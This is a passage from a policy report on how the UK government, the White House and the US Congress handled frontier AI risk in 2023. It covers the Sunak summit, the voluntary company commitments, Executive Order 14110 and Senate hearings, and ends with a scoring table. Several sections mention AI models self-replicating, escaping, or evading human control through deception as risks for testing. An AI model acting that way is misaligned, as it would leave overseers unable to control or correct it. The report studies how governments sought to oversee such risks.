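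*Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, gives more specific evidence about Matt Clifford, who began advising Sunak on the taskforce in April and later helped to organise the summit. Clifford was on leave from Entrepreneur First, an investment company he had co-founded, whose backers included Hassabis and another founder of DeepMind. This is a conflict of interest, but it links Clifford to an AI company, not to effective altruism.

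Most of the safety researchers took up their posts between June and September, after Sunak had announced the new direction, so they can help explain what the taskforce tested but not why he turned to safety. The exceptions are Clifford and Rajkumar, who were both in post from April. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" the government's boldest efforts on frontier safety, but there is no public record of what either man recommended before the May meeting. The government had already promised work on catastrophic risks in its 2021 strategy, so outsiders did not introduce the idea to Whitehall in 2023.

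Critics who say that outside interests captured British policy often blame both AI companies, which would generally want light rules, and people who feared extinction, many of whom wanted strict ones. By November, those who feared extinction had public testing and a summit on their chosen subject. The companies had avoided a law, but ministers had decided against one in March, before the Downing Street meeting. If companies influenced that decision, they probably did so through the consultations behind the white paper, where the government repeatedly mentions industry feedback.

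Critics also complained that the summit invited too narrow a group of guests and focused on hypothetical disasters at the expense of present harms. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko cautioned that long-term predictions about AI depend on extrapolation, which is "a very inexact process".

The government replied that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", a phrase both Hogarth and Sunak used. This is a good answer to people who distrust the industry, since they should want independent testing. It is less convincing when the companies decide what the testers may see. TIME reported that, after the dispute over weights, officials thought staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them. A testing body in that position can report its findings honestly and still avoid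 asking the companies for too much.

The government had been seeking a global role for Britain since Brexit, before any of these meetings took place. Sunak told his June audience that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, thought this could be a calculated attempt to boost the technology sector, and doubted that other countries would let Britain lead. This ambition helps to explain why the government chose a summit and a research institute, which a medium-sized country can set up without a market as large as the EU's. It does not explain why the government focused on frontier risk, because in March the same ambition had led to a white paper mainly about growth.

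Sunak's interests probably mattered too. He had extensive connections in Silicon Valley and was more at ease with technology than with most subjects. He ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk for Musk's social media platform, and asked him to endorse the decision to invite China. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) suggested that a prime minister with perhaps less than a year left in office might see AI as his best chance of a legacy. Gill also thought people should take Sunak at his word, because the summit was unlikely to win votes.

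Most likely, public warnings from scientists brought the danger to Sunak's attention, and the company heads then made testing practical. The wish for a global role and a legacy would have made a summit attractive. The effect of the scientists' warnings is the least certain part, because the evidence for it is TIME's anonymous sources and the order of events.

### Why Sunak did not legislate

The Conservatives had a comfortable majority in the House of Commons, so Sunak had the votes to regulate frontier AI. But in his October speech he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He added that encouraging innovation had served the country well in the past, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*.

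The argument that officials understood too little to legislate has some force. The Spanish presidency was struggling with the same difficulty that month when it tried to define a "very capable" model. But the argument applies to detailed safety standards, not to a narrower law requiring developers to give the institute access to their models. Officials could have written such a law without understanding the dangers, and the testing might have helped them understand those dangers. Irving told TIME that the institute had to preserve its relationships with the companies because the system was "purely voluntary".

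Even a narrow law would have had drawbacks for the government. Britain had spent two years promoting itself as a more lightly regulated alternative to the EU. The three companies whose models it most wanted to test were American or had an American owner, and a dispute might have ended their cooperation before a bill became law. Business groups also liked the existing position. On the day Sunak promised not to rush to regulate, the CBI (2023), which represents British employers, welcomed the promise. This does not prove that companies asked him to hold back, though on Lindblom's account of business influence they would not have needed to.

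Time was a smaller obstacle. An election had to take place by January 2025, and technology laws were slow to pass. The Online Safety Act, which grew out of proposals from 2019, became law only on the day of Sunak's speech. In the white paper, the government promised even a modest duty on regulators, to have regard to the five principles, only "when parliamentary time allows". But the government never produced a frontier AI bill that Parliament could delay, so the decision not to legislate was its own.

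The opposition criticised the mismatch between Sunak's warnings and his plans. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" who had told the public that AI might end their way of life but declined to act quickly. In February 2024 the government partly conceded the point. It predicted that every country would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable systems, but considered its existing approach sufficient for now. Labour promised binding rules before winning that July's election, but Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

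## The White House acts through company pledges and an executive order

Rishi Sunak chose not to legislate on frontier AI, though he had the votes. President Joe Biden said he wanted legislation but could not pass it himself, so his staff relied on the president's ability to summon company heads to a meeting and on powers that Congress had given presidents decades earlier for other purposes.

### What Washington had before ChatGPT

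In the first week of October 2022, the administration issued two AI policies with almost nothing in common. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* addressed unfair treatment by software, for example when an algorithm decides who gets credit. Alondra Nelson of the White House science office worked on it under the guidance of Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* (2023), a Politico profile of Reed. The 73-page blueprint was non-binding. Police use of facial recognition was one of campaigners' main worries, but the blueprint was gentler on the police than they wanted.

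Three days later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It was concerned about Chinese weapons and surveillance. These rules were binding, but only on exporters, so an American company could still train any AI model at home.

A third policy came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing the risks of AI, in January 2023, after more than a year of drafting at Congress's request. NIST mainly wanted organisations to be able to trust the systems they built or bought. One sentence in the framework advises developers to stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks. But the framework was voluntary, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments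 from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes, so any company could ignore the advice.

### Seven companies and eight promises

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him the new technology, according to Steven Levy's *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024). A magazine profile, *Arati Prabhakar*, adds that they asked ChatGPT to explain an obscure legal case to a first-grader and then to write a song. Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use it.

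That spring Reed met Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and critic of social media. Harris and his colleagues warned that the new tools would soon be able to find flaws in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. In May the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and gave them a month to suggest rules for their own industry. Reed's office then wrote a list of promises with the companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to it on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023).

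The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises. The companies would red-team their new models, partly with independent experts, and look closely at five subjects:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- what a model can do when connected to tools, including control of physical systems
- whether a model can copy itself
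- societal harms such as bias

They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, share information about dangerous capabilities, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Their remaining promises were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on major models, research bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. The text named GPT-4 as one of those existing models, so the companies promised nothing about testing the products that had caused the alarm. No company promised to withhold a model that did badly in its tests, or to let the government test it before release. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in a CNAS (2023) commentary that there should probably be limits on widely distributing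 a model that could threaten national security. The text also set no deadline or penalty.

Some of what remained was already normal practice. WilmerHale's law firm note *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) points out that many AI companies already did red-teaming. The White House itself called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and officials told Politico that this was what they could get in a month.

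Eight more companies signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them competed with OpenAI at the frontier, so the July wording would have exempted nearly everything they made. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), made the promises meaningful for these companies by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's current best. But the White House also added qualifications. A company had to examine the risks of weapons or self-replication only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and its red-teaming had to be consistent with its contracts.

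Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept their promises. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in 2024, using only what each company had published by the end of that year. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

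This method measures disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security gets no credit for it, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores therefore do not prove that companies broke their pledges. But almost a year and a half after the first signing, outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept them, and the White House had created no way to find out.

### Executive Order 14110

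Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Chun and colleagues count more than 100 tasks in it for over 50 federal bodies. Section 4 covers safety and security and contains most of the order's provisions on catastrophic risk (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The section depends on a new term, "dual-use foundation model". The term covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards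 against misuse.

Like the Spanish presidency, American officials had no good way to measure these abilities, so they also used training compute as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department defined a better measure, developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25, so the order's reporting rule, like the July promises, applied to models that did not exist yet.

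For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason, but its drafters presumably thought that a biological model far smaller than a chatbot might still help someone design a pathogen. Many such models would not meet the order's definition because they have fewer parameters and narrow training data, but the temporary rule covered "any model" above the threshold, so it seems to have included them.

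Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if the machines sat in one data centre with fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40 percent the same run would take about a month. The government would thus know where anyone in the country could train a reportable model in a matter of weeks.

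A developer above the threshold had to describe its current and planned training, say who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, those results covered whatever tests the company had chosen to run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few other subjects. Fortune (2023) accurately reported that the most powerful AI companies must share their safety test results, but the order gave the government no power to stop a release, even if the results were alarming.

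The rest of section 4 assigns tasks to agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to tell the president which kinds of model posed such risks and recommend rules for training and releasing them. The White House science office had to write a framework for how companies that sell made-to-order genetic material should screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund biological research would then require grant holders to buy only from companies that followed it.

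Two days after the order, which does not mention a safety institute, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, which already had the job of writing the testing guidelines. Congress had passed no law establishing the institute and at first appropriated no money specifically for it. Like its British counterpart, it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Paul Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce, became its head of AI safety in April 2024.

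### What a president can require without Congress

A president can tell departments how to use the powers and money they already have, but he can put a duty on a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives him the authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither gave him that authority. The order also excludes independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from its definition of an agency, and only "encourages" them to act.

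Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to help the armed forces get what they needed from industry. The Act lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones, pay for new production and demand information from companies. President Trump had used it for ventilators during the pandemic, and Biden for baby formula. The executive order uses the power to demand information, and its stated purpose is to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

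The legal objection is that the Act is about supply. The government may ask a steelmaker how much it can produce because the army might run short. But chatbots were not in short supply in 2023, and the order was meant to establish whether models were dangerous, which is a question for product regulation. The Supreme Court also held in 2022 that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, accused the administration of restricting AI development "through regulatory fiat".

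The administration could reasonably answer that the Act gives the president wide discretion to collect information and counts the protection of critical infrastructure as national defence. The Commerce Department had long used it to send compulsory surveys to whole industries. An army that depends on a model also has good reason to ask whether the model works and whether anyone has stolen its weights.

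This argument is fairly strong for reporting requirements and gets weaker the further a requirement goes beyond them. Using the Act to make developers get a licence before release would have been much harder to justify, so the choice of statute limited what the order could require. No court had ruled on the question by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet* described Biden as "invoking broad emergency powers". That description better fits another part of the order, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. For these rules, the order cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. The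 rules resembled the chip controls more than safety testing, because their purpose was to monitor what foreigners did with American machines.

### How weapons and loss of control got into the order

Reed, who led the work on the order, told Politico that the White House was concerned about home-made biological weapons but "just as worried about what scammers can do". He said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake pictures of himself and learning about cloned voices (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*). Biden also thought the government had dealt with social media too late.

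Reed added that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and had found more to worry about. The story explains little, because the film opened just nine days before the companies announced their pledges, which already covered self-replication, and aides often tell reporters such stories on the day of a signing.

More specific evidence concerns RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government on defence since the 1940s. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND researchers had been "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements. Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023) reproduces that summary, which adds that RAND took more than $15 million that year from a group financed by a Facebook co-founder. That group, Open Philanthropy, has close ties to effective altruism.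 Cruz's letter, citing Politico, states that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described their contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also claims that the order contains all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September.

Cruz is a hostile source who treats the order as a plan to control speech. He writes that it lets officials monitor every company that even considers developing a model, though very few would ever reach 10^26 operations. He also argues that it protects the large AI companies, although they were the ones that had to report. That duty was admittedly a light burden, since they had already promised to run similar tests. But RAND and Politico disagree only about how much RAND contributed, and neither disputes that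 RAND's advice arrived before Biden signed the order. This is better evidence of expert influence than any available for the UK.

RAND's work explains the form of section 4 better than it explains officials' interest in the subject. The July promises covered biological weapons and self-replication two months before Alstott testified, and no published account connects RAND with those promises. Some officials may have needed little persuading. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, and Jason Matheny, who worked in the White House before becoming RAND's president, both had ties to a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that these ties do not mean the centre or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

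Biological weapons and cyberattacks were also familiar problems in Washington, and officials were already responsible for them. At a cabinet meeting that summer, somebody asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, and it could not. No department was responsible for loss of control. The order gives it much less space and does not mention extinction. Loss of control appears as one of the three examples in the definition and, as self-replication, in the list of test results to report.

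### Did safety push out civil rights?

Many of Biden's allies feared it would. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit with ties to the industry, said in late summer that she and others were working to keep the White House focused on algorithmic bias. Boak and O'Brien report "significant pressure" from labour and civil rights groups. When the order came out, Givens said she was "thrilled".

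| Subject | What the order told agencies to do | Effect on private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Large models and computing clusters | Require reports | A new duty under the Defense Production Act |
| Foreign customers of cloud companies | Propose reporting rules | A duty once the rules are final |
| Made-to-order genetic material | Write a screening framework and tie research grants to it | Pressure through customers who hold grants |
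| Civil rights | Issue guidance on hiring and tenant screening, and report on AI in criminal justice | No new duty, though existing discrimination laws apply |
| Workers | Study job losses and publish good practice for employers | No new duty, though existing wage laws apply |
| Competition | Use existing powers against unfair dominance and help small firms get chips, data and funding | No new duty |

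The order covers all the older concerns and cites the Blueprint by name. Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order* reports that Buchanan compared AI policy to a decathlon, "where we don't get to pick and choose which events we do". Politico instead suggested, in a passage that Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes, that the White House had made the order so vast to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions". Both may be right, because a long list lets a president put off choosing. Agencies with limited staff must then choose, and Daniel Ho of Stanford University noted in Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden’s vast new AI order* that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier orders on AI.

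The executive order's new legal duties all concern security, while civil rights and workers get guidance and studies. This need not mean that security displaced those concerns, because discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, and guidance on those subjects explains laws that carry penalties. No comparable law covered a model that might help someone build a weapon.

The complaint is stronger on policing, where the EU was about to restrict live facial recognition in public places, while Biden asked mainly for a review of how the criminal justice system used AI. But concern about catastrophe is unlikely to be why Biden asked for less, since the Blueprint had made the same allowance for the police about eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

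## The United States Congress holds hearings and passes no comprehensive law

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, eight days before he met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. Congress faced the same companies as the White House, answered to the same public and heard the same warnings, but unlike Biden's staff, it could write new duties for companies into law. Over the following months, senators questioned company heads in public, proposed a licensing system and held private meetings, which had 165 guests according to Fortune (2023). Neither house ever voted on a comprehensive AI law.

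### What senators heard from Altman

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. He said Congress had failed to deal with social media in time and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Several colleagues agreed.

The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records how a warning about extinction turned into a discussion of jobs. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic who also testified, pointed out that Altman had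 still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without saying how.

Near the end of the hearing, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, listed lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections as dangers, and asked whether he had missed anything. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closer to discussing long-term risk. He told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and asked what rules they would write.

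Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models and to withdraw licences from developers that broke its safety standards. Models would have to pass tests before release, including one of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent auditors would check the results. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law could define the models it covered. Altman said training compute would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to define them by capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. Five months later, the Spanish presidency and the White House both resorted to compute.

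The law firm Pillsbury lists four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, who compared AI models to nuclear power plants. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Hawley expected companies to capture any agency and preferred to let people sue the companies.

Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to the subcommittee at a later hearing on 25 July, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counted this as the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year and reported "bipartisan unanimity" about regulating the technology, though agreeing on specific rules is much harder than agreeing that rules are needed.

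### The licensing proposal

Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law on 8 September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or used AI in high-risk ways, such as facial recognition. People could sue companies for harm, and the government would restrict exports of advanced models to China. Hawley had distrusted agencies in May, but he accepted one in an outline that also included the right to sue he had asked for, so the disagreement over licensing was open to bargaining.

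Critics thought licences would protect the leading companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few firms could cope with a licensing system. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources, not start-ups. Levine is right about start-ups that stay small, but Raji's objection applies to any that want to catch up with OpenAI, because they would eventually need a licence.

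The proposal never got past an outline, and no licensing bill came to a vote. The two senators had also introduced a narrower bill to deny generative AI companies the protection of Section 230, part of a 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected.

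### Nine closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, had started a separate effort. In June 2023 he announced his SAFE Innovation Framework, a short list of aims including security, accountability and systems whose decisions people can understand. It contained no draft law, so he planned a series of "Insight Forums" to develop one, working with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich. He thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough. "Only Congress can do the job," he said at the first forum, according to VentureBeat.

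The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reports that more than 65 of the 100 senators came but could not ask questions, and that the press and public could not attend. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI.

Later guests included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Marc Andreessen, and leaders of labour unions and civil rights groups. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities.

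Only the eighth of the nine forums, on 6 December, was devoted to catastrophic risk. It lasted two hours, and Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside the first hour for long-term risks and the second for solutions. The first forum was scheduled for six hours and the second took three. If the other seven each took two, as at least the fourth and eighth did, the forum on catastrophic risk accounted for 2 of 23 hours, or about 9 percent. Only two senators joined the four hosts for any part of that forum.

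Schumer asked the 17 guests to give, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability that AGI leads to disaster. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a double-digit percentage. He had already argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that humans would lose control of the future. Hodan Omaar, of a technology policy think tank, put the danger in the same range as other unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator.

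Russell refused to give a number because the outcome depended on what people decided to do. He told Miller that almost all the guests who answered zero had money at stake. That may be true, but it does not prove that money shaped their beliefs, since people who see no danger are more willing to invest.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer called for enforceable guardrails against short-term and long-term risks and for federal support of alignment research. Rounds told reporters it was now time for the committees to step in.

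The four hosts published a roadmap on 15 May 2024, eight months after the first forum. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research, a figure from the commission that Eric Schmidt and Robert Work had led. The roadmap also covers privacy, copyright and the Pentagon's access to AI, according to Swipe Insight's *US Senate AI Group Releases Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024). On catastrophic risk, the hosts asked committees to work out when a law should require testing before release. They did not propose licensing or draft a general AI law.

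In July the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. A House task force published its own recommendations in December 2024, too late for the House to act on them.

### Why no law passed

People have blamed the lack of a comprehensive law on divided party control, overlapping committees, too few technical staff, disagreement over licensing, fear of China, and company lobbying. All six were present in 2023, so the history of the licensing proposal can't show which of them mattered. Three other bills provide better evidence of their separate effects.

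The first is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. Democrats then controlled both houses and the presidency, yet neither house voted on it. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, objected that it would override California's stronger privacy law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

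A technology bill can therefore fail without divided control or disagreement over licensing. The privacy bill did not involve licensing, and committee staff had managed to write a long and technical text. Its failure is better evidence that one chair can stop a bill with wide support, and that Congress struggles to decide whether federal law should override state law. It does not show that the companies were blameless. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said at the May hearing that Congress had failed on privacy even though industry had been asking for a law, but many companies wanted a national law partly to replace stricter state ones.

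Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the second bill in September 2023 with Hawley, Coons and the Republican Susan Collins. It would have banned deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates in political advertisements. Klobuchar chaired the committee responsible for federal elections, so she did not have to negotiate with another committee's chair. Microsoft endorsed the bill, and Schumer called AI in elections one of his highest priorities. Klobuchar's committee approved it 9 to 2 in May 2024, but some Republicans feared limits on political speech, and the Senate never passed it.

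A shortage of votes seems a likelier cause of that failure than overlapping committees, technical difficulty or fear of China. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and the Democrats had 51 seats, so even a narrow bill needed substantial Republican support or a lot of scarce floor time.

By contrast, in April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and TikTok lobbied hard, yet the law took only about seven weeks to pass. Party leaders put it in a foreign aid package that both sides wanted to pass. Congress can evidently overcome divided control and lobbying when both parties see a Chinese threat, though TikTok had fewer allies in Washington than an American company would have.

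Fear of China mostly worked against regulating AI. Altman warned at the hearing that an agency might slow American industry and let China move ahead. Schumer asked the eighth forum whether other countries would match American limits on AGI. That afternoon, at the ninth, he referred to China eight times in a speech of about 450 words, and most industry guests asked for more public money. This concern helps explain why the senators' roadmap was definite about research funding but tentative about testing. It does little to explain why the privacy and election bills failed.

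The evidence on lobbying is the hardest to interpret because the companies disagreed. OpenAI publicly supported licensing, while IBM opposed a new agency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Companies may have privately resisted what they publicly supported. Wang tried to check for the EU whether clauses disappeared after company meetings, but nobody can do the same for the US because senators never published successive drafts of a licensing bill.

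The biggest reasons Congress passed no comprehensive law were that a bill could be stopped at many points and that no version had the support of 60 senators. Divided party control worsened both problems but did not create them. Republicans won the presidency and both houses in November 2024, and still no comprehensive law followed, though this is weak evidence about the effect of divided control because the new majority generally wanted less regulation.

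### The congressional fellows

In May, Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, and nobody disputed it. Outside organisations had begun to supply people who understood it. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND's AI research, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

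Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay the fellows' salaries. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Others feared that the fellows would draw attention away from bias and misinformation.

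Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing.

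The fellows were not the only route for these ideas. In April 2023, a month before Altman's testimony and five months before the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Experts therefore had access early enough to have influenced the outline. This is far from proof that they did, because Altman and Graham had argued for licences in public and Blumenthal could have taken the idea from them.

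Congress passed no comprehensive law, even though people worried about catastrophe had staff in the right offices, testified at hearings and had a forum on their chosen subject. Their access may have helped put licensing on the agenda, but it could not secure the votes to pass a bill. RAND also advised the White House, where officials could put recommendations into an executive order without needing 60 votes in the Senate. This contrast suggests expert access matters most where few people have to agree.

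The comparison is imperfect because a fellow is only a temporary member of one senator's staff, and Congress has 535 voting members. A supporter of the expert-access explanation could argue that the experts had reached too few members. The case is also weak evidence about whether poor access caused the neglect before 2022, when Horizon did not exist.

### The position in late 2026

As of October 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The narrower Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Several states have gone further. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and California has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A New York law similar to California's takes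 effect in January 2027. The dispute over state law that helped stop the privacy bill has continued, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a plan to discourage states from regulating AI.

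## Strong words and binding duties compared

In 2023, American senators discussed the risk of extinction from AI but passed no binding rules for AI companies, while Chinese regulators imposed binding rules on chatbots that did not mention extinction. A fair comparison of the five cases should therefore score what officials said about catastrophic risk separately from what companies had to do.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detailed voluntary framework and a binding rule can address the same problem but create different duties. Its method for comparing governments records legal force separately and ties each score to a particular provision. This report does the same but also counts enforcement, which the paper leaves out.

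Checking the provision itself prevents mistakes like one in *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025), which compares the same four governments. Al-Maamari writes that China's measures of August 2023 forbid material that may disrupt economic or social order. That clause was in the April draft, but the CAC, China's internet regulator, removed it from the final version.

### The coding rule

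The score for words depends on the clearest statement about catastrophic risk in 2023 by an official or in an official text:

- 0: no statement
- 1: words that could refer to catastrophe but have a milder reading, such as a call for human control
- 2: an official text or senior figure names a catastrophe or a route to one, such as biological weapons or loss of control
- 3: the head of the government, or the nearest equivalent, warns the public of extinction or something comparable
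- 4: the same person also makes that danger the main subject of a speech or policy

For duties, a government gets one point for each test it passes:

- Legal force: a company that ignores the duty breaks the law.
- Coverage: the duty applies to at least one general-purpose model that was public by the end of 2023.
- Before release: the company must do something before it offers the model to the public.
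- Penalties: the authorities can punish a breach.
- Enforcement: by early December 2026, an authority had used its powers on a company.

A measure without legal force scores zero on all five tests. The scores cover texts that governments had settled by the end of 2023, even if the duties began later. A question mark after an entry means that a careful reader could score it one point differently. A question mark after a total means that at least one of the entries in that total is doubtful.

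The five tests appear separately only for duties on catastrophic risk, with a single total for AI duties of any kind.

| Case | Words (0–4) | Any AI duty (0–5) | Legal force | Coverage | Before release | Penalties | Enforcement | Duty on catastrophic risk (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3? | 5? | 1 | 1? | 1 | 1 | 1? | 5? |
| China | 2? | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
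| United Kingdom | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
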